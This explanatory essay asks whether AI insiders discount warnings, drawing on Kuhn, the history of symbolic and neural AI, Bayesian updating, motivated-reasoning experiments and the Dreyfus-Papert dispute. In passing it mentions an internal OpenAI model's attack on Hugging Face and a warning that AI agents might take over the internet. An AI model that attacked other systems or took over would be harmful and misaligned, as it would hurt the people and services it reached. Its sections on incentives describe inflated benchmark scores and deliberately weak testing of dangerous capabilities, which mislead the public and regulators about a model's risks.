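# How AI insiders judge warnings about the limits of their own methods

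## What the claim says and what would show it to be true

People who build artificial intelligence (AI) often hear warnings about their methods. Some critics say a method will never reach a certain ability, and others say it will produce systems nobody can control. The builders are often accused of dismissing these warnings because their beliefs, careers and funding depend on the method. The accusation matters to the public because the companies that train the most capable models also do much of the testing that informs people about what those models can do and how dangerous they are.

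The charge concerns insiders, people whose work, pay or standing depends on the approach they are judging. Lab staff are the clearest example. An engineer's salary at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, depends on whether OpenAI's training methods turn out to be sound. A university professor who works with the same methods is also an insider, though a weaker example. In *Implications for AI Research*, Ted Senator compares the AI boom of the 1980s with the present one and notes that the bust after a boom reduces research funding as well as commercial investment.

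Insiders share a paradigm, a word that owes its present use to Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science who published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962. In Kuhn's narrow sense, a paradigm is a model achievement, such as Ptolemy's computations of planetary positions, that later researchers imitate and use to judge their own results. In the wider sense, it includes the methods, standards and theories that a community builds around such achievements. Most research is then "normal science", which means solving puzzles within that framework. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that researchers in such a period do not test the framework itself, and that they ignore anomalies or explain them away if they can. Kuhn thought this commitment was necessary for progress. He also held that a community will not give up a paradigm until it has another,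 because rejecting one without a substitute means rejecting science itself, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn* paraphrases him. The word fits AI a little loosely, because Kuhn allowed a mature science only one paradigm at a time and AI has usually had at least two camps.

Warnings about a paradigm come in two kinds. A capability warning is a claim that an approach will fail to reach some ability. In 2021, IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* said that deep-learning systems "can't generalize their abilities from one task to another", a claim that general-purpose models soon made outdated. A safety warning is a claim that people cannot adequately understand or control the systems an approach produces, or make them reliable. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports one from Dario Amodei,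 the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Because Amodei is so clearly an insider, his warning counts against the charge in its simplest form.

### Symbolic AI, neural networks and the frontier labs

Symbolic AI started from the idea that programmers can write knowledge as explicit rules and have a computer reason from them logically. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of its leading figures, argued that enough structured facts and premises would eventually produce broad intelligence. Artificial neural networks, which are loosely based on the brain, consist of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Training adjusts the weights on examples until the network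 produces the right outputs. Because nobody writes the rules down, people can't simply read them off after training.

Symbolic methods dominated from the 1960s to the 1980s, although work on neural networks had begun earlier. In 1957 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt proposed the perceptron, an image-recognition network with only one layer of adjustable weights. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on what such machines cannot do. The usual example is the problem "one or the other but not both". Take a single unit that fires when the weighted sum of two on-off inputs exceeds a threshold *t*. It must not fire when both inputs are off, so *t* is at least zero. It must fire when either input is on alone, so each weight is greater than *t*. The sum of the weights is then greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on, and no choice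 of weights can prevent this. The Nobel Committee for Physics attributes a hiatus in funding for neural network research to the book in its *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024).

Symbolic AI peaked commercially in the 1980s with expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgment in a narrow field. "Knowledge engineers" interviewed the specialist, turned the answers into rules and ran them on test cases. They traced each mistake to the rule responsible and returned to the specialist for a correction. The showpiece was XCON, which turned customers' orders for DEC computers into manufacturing configurations. Its first release held 480 rules, and DEC reported that XCON and a sister system together cut its costs by over $40 million a year. The market collapsed at the end of the decade, and accounts differ on why. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a column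 in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh stresses that companies that bought software to replace scarce experts had to hire new experts to maintain it. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff doing this maintenance. IEEE Spectrum blames specialised hardware that could not compete with cheap desktop computers.

Neural networks came back slowly. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation, a procedure that calculates how much each weight contributes to the error and adjusts the weight accordingly, could train networks with an extra layer of units between input and output. Such networks can solve problems that the perceptron could not. American banks used them from the mid-1990s to read handwritten digits on cheques, but neural networks stayed marginal until the 2010s, as Haigh recounts in a sequel, *Between the Booms*, also in Communications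 of the ACM. That changed in 2012, when a network named AlexNet won ImageNet, a contest in sorting photographs, with errors on 15 percent of images, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up. Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, has been the dominant approach since, and most of what is now called AI is based on it.

Deep learning's insiders were once outsiders in AI. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *Neurons spike back*, write that the symbolic camp long "mocked and ostracized" neural network techniques. Several people who now defend deep learning, or warn about it, spent decades hearing from better-placed colleagues that it would never work. That experience might have taught them to take dissent seriously, but it might equally have taught them that people who doubt neural networks are usually wrong.

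Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general models, which are very large networks. They test these models, sell access to them and publish self-assessments, which are their own judgments of what a model can do and how dangerous it is. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, reproduces a statement in which OpenAI promised to publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations and its reasons for deciding to deploy.

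### Four premises

The charge against insiders is really four premises run together:

1. Insiders give warnings less weight than the evidence warrants.
2. Their errors run in a consistent direction, in favour of the approach they work in.
3. Motives, careers or funding cause those errors.
4. Other people should therefore trust insiders' self-assessments less.

Insiders discount a warning when they give it less weight than its wording suggests, and many warnings deserve to be discounted. To show that insiders go too far, a critic needs a standard for what the evidence supported at the time, and the eventual outcome is a poor substitute. If an insider gives a warning a 10 percent chance and it comes true, the insider may have misjudged the evidence, or this may have been the one time in ten. A long record of forecasts would help distinguish these explanations. If the warnings that insiders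 rate at 10 percent come true three times in ten, insiders are underweighting them. Without such a record, the next best test is to compare insiders' judgments with those of people who know the same technical facts and have nothing at stake. A handful of famous cases proves little either way, because a dismissed warning that came true makes a better story than one that came to nothing.

A group can misjudge warnings badly without being biased, if its errors fall on both sides. The premise that insiders err in one direction would gain support if their errors mostly favoured their own approach, with abilities arriving later than promised and dangers sooner. Errors that were scattered, or that leaned towards alarm, would count against it. Talk of "discounting warnings" tends to hide the fact that an insider who dismisses every warning about limits on capability expects very powerful systems,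 and may be more frightened of them for that reason. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over what he called "gambling with our lives", also wrote, "Do not underestimate the power of this technology." Anyone who measures the direction of insiders' errors has to do it separately for capability and for safety, or the errors may cancel out.

If insiders do lean one way, money or ambition may not be the cause. They may simply know more than their critics. They may have absorbed the paradigm in training, in which case Kuhn's account predicts that they would resist anomalies even if none of them stood to gain financially. Or the doubters may never have applied for the job, so that the staff agree without anyone having changed their mind. Any of these would produce a link between employment and confidence, so the link alone is weak evidence that money or ambition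 causes the lean. Better evidence would come from comparing people with the same knowledge but different stakes, such as two groups who have the same information but are paid by different organizations, or from researchers whose estimates shift when they join or leave a company. The causal premise would be in doubt if people with no stake leaned the same way, or if insiders had held the same opinions before they had anything to lose.

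The last premise advises readers to trust a company's report on its own model less. This is best read as less than they would trust the same report from a body with equal access to the model and no stake in the answer. Outside tests would support this advice if they kept finding models more dangerous, or less able, than their developers had reported. The case for it would be weaker if the tests agreed with the developers, or if outside assessors missed problems because they saw too little. The advice can be sound even if the other premises fail, because a company whose scientists judge every warning fairly can still publish selectively. For example, *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes reporting test results only for models with safeguards in place, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if users got around the safeguards.

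### Incentives to overstate and to understate

Distrusting what a lab says is useful only if the reader knows which way to correct for bias, and a lab's interests do not all bias it in the same direction. When it raises money or looks for customers, it gains from claiming high capability. Labs usually support such claims with scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) states as a formal proposition that when scores affect market access, regulation or reputation, firms have reason to steer benchmark design towards what they do well, and that this incentive grows with the stakes and with how easily private parties can influence the design.

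*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes two cases. In the first, Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, said in an interview that the results for Meta's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks. The second involves FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with which OpenAI advertised its o3 model at the end of 2024. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's creation, kept the partnership secret until the release, and agreed only verbally not to train the model on the problems. LeCun's remark is testimony that the results were inflated, from someone who had been in a position to know. The FrontierMath arrangement shows a conflict of interest, which is a good reason to want a second test but doesn't prove that the score was wrong.

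A low test score is attractive to a developer when a high one would bring expense and delay. Under several labs' safety policies, a model that reaches a set level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, triggers further duties that can bring both. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), performance depends so heavily on the choice of test examples and prompts that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do a given dangerous thing. A developer who would like a model to fail such a test can therefore stop trying early, without falsifying anything. The same company may have reason to push hard for a top score in mathematics and to test less thoroughly for skill with pathogens. A reader who marked down all of its claims about ability by the same amount would then be adjusting the pathogen result in the wrong direction.

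Statements of alarm are harder to judge, because the ability that makes a model dangerous may also make it worth buying. In 2026 Anthropic presented its Mythos model as able to get past sophisticated cybersecurity measures and outperform people in that field. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissed this as fear-based marketing (Neowin, *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*). By that September, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei were both saying publicly that the leading American models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing before release. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and a hand in writing their own safety rules (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, carried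 by ABC News, 2026). Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, added that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms already under way, such as the military use of AI. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI replied that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

Coxon had insisted that the builders' fear "is not a marketing stunt". Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, replies that the risk can be real and the warning can still sell the product, whether or not anyone intends it to. That seems right, but a sincere company and a cynical one might issue the same statement, so an outsider has little to go on. It helps somewhat to know what the speaker gives up by making the statement. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarises a discussion among editors at TechCrunch, a technology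 news outlet, in *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), whose title asks whether the warnings are real worry or another way of showing off. Kirsten Korosec argued that in the current market a more dangerous model may even raise a company's valuation, in which case an executive would give up little by issuing a warning. Anthony Ha set Coxon apart from the executives because Coxon had given up a job. Sean O'Kane pointed to the incidents themselves, among them an internal OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thought these looked less like polished publicity than like signs that the companies did not fully understand how their models behave.

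## When discounting a warning is reasonable and when it is bias

A warning is weak evidence if the person who gives it would probably have given it anyway. That holds for an executive's alarm about dangerous models, and equally for a critic's prediction that a research programme will stall. Bayes' rule, the basic rule of probability for changing a belief in the light of evidence, makes the point exact. In its odds form it is:

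*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Prior odds are the odds before seeing the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a researcher gives an approach an 80 percent chance of clearing some obstacle, so the odds of failure are 1 to 4, or 0.25. A critic who objects to most of the field's current work objects to this approach too. The critic had a 0.9 probability of objecting if the approach is going to fail, and a 0.6 probability if it is going to succeed. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5, which raises the odds of failure to 0.375, a chance of about 27 percent. Even if the critic wrote that the approach is doomed, the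 researcher has reason to raise the chance of failure by only seven points, from 20 percent. The critic's silence would have been stronger evidence. It had a 0.1 probability if the approach is going to fail and 0.4 if it is going to succeed, so it would have cut the chance of failure to about 6 percent.

Suppose someone runs an experiment that tests the obstacle directly, and the result is bad. The probability of a bad result was 0.8 if the approach will fail and 0.1 if it will succeed. The ratio is 8, so the odds of failure rise from 0.25 to 2, and the chance of failure should rise from 20 percent to about 67 percent. A researcher who treats the result as another complaint from the usual critics, and raises the estimate only to 27 percent, is biased. A good result would have had probability 0.2 if the approach will fail and 0.9 if it will succeed, and should have lowered the chance of failure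 to about 5 percent. Anyone who would have been reassured by a good result has no grounds for dismissing the bad one.

In real disputes nobody knows these probabilities, and most of the argument is about the ratio. An insider who says that the test was badly built, or that critics always talk this way, is in effect arguing for a ratio of 1.5, while the critic argues for 8. Only the technical details can settle who is right. People can also easily count the same evidence several times. If ten critics object because they have all read the same paper, their objections together provide little more evidence than the paper alone.

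### Motive, prior belief and pretence

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Kunda (1990) gave the standard account of how wishes affect such judgments. She defined motivation as "any wish, desire, or preference" about the outcome of reasoning, and separated the wish to be accurate, whatever the answer, from the wish to reach a particular answer, which she called a directional goal. People who want to be accurate use the methods of thinking they consider most appropriate, while people with a directional goal use those they consider most likely to yield the answer they want. "Motivated reasoning" now usually means only the directional kind, in which people judge evidence by a standard that shifts with the conclusion they want.

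In Kunda's account, people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they give up the conclusion if they cannot. Their wish biases what they recall when they build that case. For example, a student who wants to succeed academically recalls past successes more readily than failures. An engineer who wants a method to keep improving might likewise remember each time it broke through a predicted limit and forget the times it did not. Everything the engineer recalled could be true, and the review would feel fair to the engineer. Motives therefore have the most influence where the evidence is ambiguous. They can strongly bias an insider's forecast of what an approach will achieve in ten years, but hardly affect the insider's judgment of whether a program passed a public test yesterday.

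Someone who sees the bad experimental result and still expects the approach to work may be responding soundly to the evidence, even if this looks like motivated reasoning from outside. If this person began with a 98 percent chance of success, a likelihood ratio of 8 in favor of failure raises the chance of failure from 2 percent to only about 14 percent, so Bayes' rule requires them to remain confident. Whether 98 percent was a reasonable starting estimate is a separate question.

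Confirmation bias is a tendency to favour what one already believes, whether or not one likes it. For example, a researcher who is convinced that models deceive their users, and dreads it, may see deception in an ambiguous transcript. Confirmation bias would explain that reading, whereas wishful thinking about model safety would favour the opposite one.

Finally, a speaker who is insincere about a warning may still have updated on it correctly. An executive who privately puts the chance of failure at 67 percent but tells investors it is 20 percent has not made a reasoning error. Better training in judgment would not prevent this, but a penalty for false statements might.

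### How people grade studies they disagree with

In the best-known experiment on the subject, from 1979, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and picked 48 with firm views, half in favour and half opposed. Each student read two invented studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and one that it does not, and rated how well the researchers had conducted each study on a scale from −8 to 8. The experimenters varied which research method went with which conclusion, so a preference for one method could not explain the ratings. Supporters of the death penalty gave the study that found deterrence 1.5 and the other −1.6. Opponents gave the study that found deterrence −2.1 and the other −0.3. Ratings of how convincing the studies were showed the same split.

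Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people online in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* and found much the same result. Supporters rated the study that agreed with them 3.24 points better conducted than the one that disagreed, while opponents rated the second study 2.81 points better than the first.

Lord and his colleagues also concluded that mixed evidence drives people apart, but this conclusion has held up less well. After reading both studies, supporters of the death penalty reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of it, and opponents 1.7 points further against it. But every student had read the same mixture, so there was no comparison group. Guess and Coppock randomly gave other participants different mixtures and found that people on both sides moved towards the evidence they received. Among people with moderate initial views, each study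 that found deterrence raised belief in deterrence by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and each study against it lowered belief by about as much. The estimates for people with extreme views ran in the same directions but were less certain. So a person can call a study shoddy and still learn from it. The same may be true of an insider who writes a scathing review of a critic's paper, and the review alone will not show whether the insider's view has changed.

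Scientists judge research in a similar way. Jonathan Koehler, also a psychologist, published two experiments on them in 1993. In the first, graduate students in the sciences gave better ratings to research reports whose conclusions they agreed with. Koehler's interpretation, as summarised in *Effect of Belief Bias on the Development of Undergraduate Students’ Reasoning*, was that scientists tend to assume a study was done properly if they agree with it, and become sceptical only if they disagree.

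For his second experiment, Koehler wrote to people who had already taken sides in public: 195 parapsychologists, who study claims of telepathy and the like, and 131 members of sceptics' organisations. According to the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), 38 percent of the parapsychologists (about 74 people) and 30 percent of the sceptics (about 39) replied. Each received a description of an invented telepathy experiment. Koehler varied whether the experiment had found telepathy and how good its methods were, for instance in how it randomised the targets and whether the judges were blind to them. Both groups rated the experiment higher when its result agreed with their views. The sceptics did so somewhat more than the parapsychologists, though the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.10).

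Of these experiments, this one most closely matches the charge against AI insiders, because the parapsychologists' standing depended on the field under test. But the sceptics, who were outsiders, showed at least as large a tilt in their ratings. The samples were small and most of the people invited did not respond, so the comparison between the groups is uncertain. Still, the sceptics' tilt suggests that tilted ratings alone do not prove self-interest.

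Expertise does not seem to remove bias from prior beliefs. In *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, Doebel and Hassani (2023) asked undergraduates and psychologists to judge invented findings. Only graduate students and faculty could spot weak experimental results, but prior beliefs still swayed the psychologists more than the undergraduates.

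### Separating motive from prior belief

People with no preference about the result could produce the ratings in these experiments, because a surprising result is a sign that a study may be flawed. The ratings alone therefore do not demonstrate motivated reasoning. Suppose a researcher is 80 percent sure that a method works and thinks that 70 percent of studies in the field are sound. A sound study gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, and a flawed one half the time. By Bayes' rule, the researcher should consider a study about 78 percent likely to be sound if it reports that the method works, but only about 55 percent likely if it reports that the method fails. For a critic who gives the method a 20 percent chance of working, the two figures should be swapped.

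This defence justifies the low rating, but it does not justify ignoring the study. With these numbers, the researcher should still raise the estimated chance that the method fails from 20 percent to about 47 percent. Even without a motive, the researcher might make the error of marking the study down because of its result and then using the lower mark to give the result less weight. That counts the prior belief twice and raises the estimate to only about 39 percent.

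Critics of motivation research had raised this objection since the 1970s. Kunda reports that some theorists concluded the dispute could not be settled, because every finding could be explained either by motivation or by cognition alone. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) applied the objection to two popular kinds of experiment. In one, experimenters describe identical methods but switch the conclusion, as Koehler did. In the other, they attribute identical information to a friendly or an unfriendly political party. Such experiments isolate motive only if the switch changes nothing else that affects reasoning, and Tappin and his colleagues argue that it often changes something else. A different conclusion can be less plausible as well as less welcome, and a different party can seem a less reliable source. This difficulty,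 known as the identification problem, applies equally to anyone judging why an AI researcher dismissed a critical paper.

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, found a way around this problem. He asked Americans factual questions with a political edge, such as what the murder rate was at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Each person gave a median guess, a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was above or below their guess. The message came from one of two sources, one always right and the other always wrong, and people had to judge which. Since they considered "above" and "below" equally likely, either message was as probable from one source as from the other. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, however strong a person's prior beliefs, because Thaler built the message around each person's own guess.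 This also rules out confirmation bias. He paid people for accuracy, which gave them a reason to report what they thought.

The 897 participants who preferred one party to the other still rated a message about 9 percentage points more likely to be true when it favoured their party, and Thaler confirmed the result in a second experiment a year later. So motivated reasoning exists, and we can compare its size with the earlier examples. Near the middle of the scale, multiplying the odds by about 1.2 for a welcome message and dividing them by 1.2 for an unwelcome one produces a gap of 9 points. A researcher with that much bias would treat the ratio of 8 from the diagnostic experiment as about 6.7 and put the chance of failure at 63 percent instead of 67, far above the 27 percent estimated by the biased researcher described earlier.

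If critical evidence about an approach arrives as a series of small disappointments, a modest bias is enough to hide it. Ten independent findings with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 each should together raise the chance of failure from 20 percent to about 61 percent, but someone who divided each ratio by 1.2 would stay at 20 percent. This is an illustration with borrowed numbers, since nobody knows whether AI researchers share the bias of Thaler's participants or have a larger one.

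Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, wanted a test of motivated reasoning that would work with ordinary political information. They used the fact that the order of evidence doesn't matter under Bayes' rule, because the log of the posterior odds is the log of the prior odds plus the log of each likelihood ratio. But if people interpret arguments in light of their party's position, it should matter whether they learn that position before or after the arguments.

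In their first study, 1,500 Americans judged real ballot proposals, each shown with an argument for or against it and a list of politicians who had endorsed or opposed it. Endorsement by a person's own party raised support by about 12 points. Participants also rated arguments that matched their prior opinion about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, the same pattern as in the grading experiments, so they would have looked biased on that older kind of test. But seeing the endorsement first did not increase its effect, and the data ruled out an increase of even one point.

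The second study, with another 1,500 people, left out the parties and told each participant to write an argument for or against a proposal. Being on the "for" side raised a person's own support by 7.1 points when they learned their side after reading the information. The effect grew by 4.7 points when they knew their side beforehand. The two researchers found only weak evidence of how this happens. Participants' beliefs drifted towards their assigned side as they received each item of information, but they did not reliably remember convenient facts better.

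Little and Nunnari speculate that politicians and activists may be more prone to motivated reasoning than voters because they spend their time arguing. If the same is true in AI, a founder who pitches an approach to investors every week is more likely to reason this way than an engineer who runs the tests, even if both own the same number of shares. People who accuse insiders of bias usually don't distinguish between the two.

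The order test would also miss someone whose wishes shaped only their prior belief and who then treats all later evidence fairly, because that person would show no order effect. Little and Nunnari think almost no design could detect this bias. They add that it does less harm in the long run, since people who treat enough evidence fairly eventually come to agree.

*Bayesian or biased?*, by Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, compared people's political beliefs after new information with an unbiased Bayesian benchmark. People who did better on a test of analytic thinking came closer to the benchmark. This is some evidence against a common suspicion about experts, that cleverness only makes people better at rationalising.

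### From "they have a motive" to "they are wrong"

Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. An example in AI is "they are paid to believe in this method, so the method will fail". One flaw in that argument is that people can have a motive without acting on it. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (Thaler, 2020) examined which questions bring out motivated reasoning and concluded that good news alone is not enough. Even a financial stake in the answer may have little effect, since *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026) found an average shift of only 1.7 points.

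Suppose, though, that the motive does influence what experts say. Let the chance of failure again be 20 percent, and let a disinterested expert say that the approach will succeed. If such an expert would say so with probability 0.9 when the approach will succeed and 0.2 when it will fail, the chance of failure falls to about 5 percent. Now suppose the listener learns that the expert's salary depends on the approach, and that people in that position give the same assurance with probability 0.95 when the approach will succeed and 0.85 when it will fail. The assurance is then weak evidence, and the chance of failure goes back up to about 18 percent. It would rise above 20 percent only if insiders were more likely to give assurances when the approach was going to fail. This is possible, since a company in trouble may advertise more, but it would need separate evidence.

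The same insider's warning would carry much more weight. With these probabilities, the insider predicts failure instead of giving the assurance with probability 0.15 if the approach will fail and 0.05 if it will succeed. A warning is therefore three times as likely if the approach will fail, so hearing one raises the chance of failure from 20 percent to about 43 percent. This is the usual reason for listening to people who speak against their own interest. It applies only if the warning is against their interest, which is doubtful when a frightening model is also an attractive product.

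The motive behind a warning matters much less when listeners can check the argument for themselves. Marvin Minsky was a leader of symbolic AI and had reason to welcome bad news about a rival method. His motive does not affect the proof that a single-layer perceptron cannot compute "one or the other but not both", which anyone can verify in a few lines. He and Papert also suspected, without proof, that networks with more layers would be no better. A reader in 1969 who could not judge that prediction independently had good reason to consider who was making it. Motive is also relevant to most claims about the future of an approach, and to many claims about tests that only the developer has run, because listeners cannot check those for themselves either.

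Critics have motives as well. Someone who has predicted for twenty years that an approach will fail has a reputation that depends on its failure, and the sceptics in Koehler's study gave biased marks even though they had no product to sell. An insider's salary isn't enough to refute their argument, because by the same standard we would have to dismiss critics for having reputations to protect.

Insiders can reduce the suspicion of bias if they act early enough. Kunda describes experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which expecting to justify their judgments made people reason more carefully, but only if they knew they would have to do so before they saw the information. A researcher can likewise write down, before an experiment runs, how probable a bad result would be if the approach works and how probable if it does not. Someone who has written that a bad result is 8 times as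 likely if the approach doesn't work can't easily lower that figure to 1.5 after seeing the result without giving a reason. An insider's inability to name any result that would count against the approach is a better reason for outsiders to distrust them than their salary is.

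## How symbolic AI and expert-system researchers received warnings

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made dated predictions about symbolic AI, which can therefore be checked. Simon presented them in a banquet speech to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, and the two men published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Within ten years, he said, a computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it from competing. A computer would also prove an important new theorem and write music that critics thought had real aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them.

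When the ten years ended, no computer was close to winning the chess title. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion in 1997, thirty years late, and important new theorems took even longer. The forecast about psychology came closest, since psychologists began to describe thinking as information processing, though most of their theories never became programs. At least one reader of the early papers on Newell and Simon's chess program claims to have laughed at the chess forecast "because I knew too much about chess", in a recollection reproduced in Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*. People are probably more likely to remember laughing at a forecast if it failed.

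### Dreyfus on context and skill

The best-known early attack on these expectations came from Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His brother Stuart was a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and through him RAND hired Dreyfus to evaluate Newell and Simon's work (Brey, 2001). Paul Armer, who hired him, had expected an impartial critic. According to *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, Armer held the paper back for a time, then decided that disliking its conclusion was no reason to suppress it. RAND published the paper as *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), even though it was supporting the research that Dreyfus attacked.

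Dreyfus first reviewed the field's record in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and in each he found early success followed by a stall. The chess program that Newell and Simon wrote with J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. That year Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but this did not happen. Five US agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation and had mostly learned how complicated syntax and meaning are.

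Most of this evidence came from insiders. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation, wrote that the first researchers expected a working system soon because they had solved so many problems quickly, but that the few left were the hard ones. Anthony Oettinger, who built the first mechanical dictionary, called the outlook for high-quality translation grim. In 1962 Newell published an account of the unsolved problems in his own programs, with what Dreyfus called "a candor rare in the field". The National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (1997) describes him as increasingly occupied afterwards with the programs' limitations. Simon, who wrote that memoir, was hardly neutral, but Newell's 1962 paper supports him. Anyone who had read these authors by 1965 had good reason to move Simon's predicted dates later, whatever they thought of Dreyfus.

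Dreyfus went further and argued that the stall had a permanent cause. A program that bets on horses may do quite well by considering each horse's age, jockey and past results. But sometimes a horse's allergy to goldenrod or a jockey's recent fight with the owner decides the race, and nobody can list all such facts in advance. A program would never finish checking everything that might be relevant, but if it left things out, it would sometimes miss what a person would notice. Dreyfus thought people avoid this problem because most of what they know stays at the edge of awareness, where it can direct their attention without their going through it item by item.

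Dreyfus saw the same ability in skilled chess. Simon had recorded a player thinking aloud and used the transcript as evidence that people search through possibilities much as programs do. In the transcript, the player first notices that one of the opponent's rooks is undefended, and only then works through moves and replies. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a human player considers fewer than 100 positions before a move. Dreyfus argued that a player who considers so few could not have found the rook by checking every piece and its possible defenders. He called noticing the rook "zeroing in" and working through the moves "counting out", and he thought programs could only count out. Zeroing in is a tacit skill, which people have without being able to state its rules.

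Language raised a related difficulty. In Bar-Hillel's example "the box was in the pen", readers take the pen to be an enclosure because a box does not fit inside a writing pen. Context fixes the meaning of each word, but it consists of other words that may be just as ambiguous. Dreyfus argued that a program that has to make every meaning exact must settle all of them before it can settle any. People avoid this problem by leaving meanings partly vague and making them only as precise as the occasion requires.

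From these arguments Dreyfus concluded that programs could handle rote association and simple formal tasks such as logic and draughts, but would get only a little way with complex formal games such as chess, and nowhere with natural language, ill-defined problems or varied and distorted patterns. Significant progress there "must await computers of an entirely different sort", and he thought the limit was near. He granted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the physics of a brain, but objected that nobody knew the equations and that solving them would take far too long.

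Dreyfus was right about the timetable and right that programmers who wrote explicit rules would have trouble with context, as the makers of expert systems found out twenty years later. But he was wrong about digital computers. Chess programs now beat every human player, and neural networks on digital machines translate languages and read distorted handwriting without a list of rules, which fits his account of skill rather well. He expected this flexibility to come from a new kind of machine, but it came from training software on examples.

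### Papert's reply and the chess game

Seymour Papert, a mathematician in MIT's AI group who would soon publish his own criticism of the perceptron with Minsky, answered Dreyfus in January 1968 with a draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (Papert, 1968). Papert pointed out that Dreyfus had conflated three claims: that computers have some limit in principle, that AI research had stagnated, and that the limit lay close to what programs could already do.

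Papert objected that Dreyfus, in arguing that AI was limited in principle, was asking machines to be superhuman. A betting program that ignores goldenrod will sometimes do worse than a well-informed person, but so will most people. Dreyfus also argued that the field had stagnated, but he had taken nearly all his examples from an anthology of its earliest papers, and Papert thought many of those programs had played badly because of bugs. Papert added that researchers in a maturing field stop building whole demonstrations and work on technical parts, as they had in aviation, and that an amateur mistakes this for stagnation.

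Dreyfus's weakest claim was that AI was near its limit, because he had never considered the size of computers. Papert wrote that even if existing machines had failed, one could ask what a machine with a thousand or a million times their capacity would do. This point has held up better than any other in the exchange. Computer capacity has since grown by far more than a million times, and both championship-level computer chess and deep learning needed that growth.

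Papert also found plain mistakes. Dreyfus had written that a draughts program can explore all possibilities to a depth of "as many as twenty moves". Even with only five legal moves at each turn, looking twenty moves ahead means examining 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, sequences. At one microsecond each, a single move would take three years. Papert allowed that the phrase might mean "twenty or fewer", but that reading would not support the distinction Dreyfus wanted to draw between draughts and chess.

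The chess game became the most famous part of the quarrel. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Papert arranged for him to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and it beat him soundly. SIGART, a newsletter for AI researchers, printed the game with Dreyfus's sentence as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction. His sentence does describe existing programs, but he had offered their weakness as a sign that AI was near its limits, and a strong program so soon afterwards was evidence against that claim. The game was not evidence about translation or everyday language, where his case was better.

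Dreyfus had also accused Simon of hiding the difficulties with chess, but Papert had the stronger case on this point. The 1962 article that Dreyfus said gave the impression of imminent success was about rules that human players could follow to find winning combinations. Four months later, Newell, Shaw and Simon published their judgment that existing chess programs were mediocre, which Dreyfus quoted elsewhere in the paper that accused Simon.

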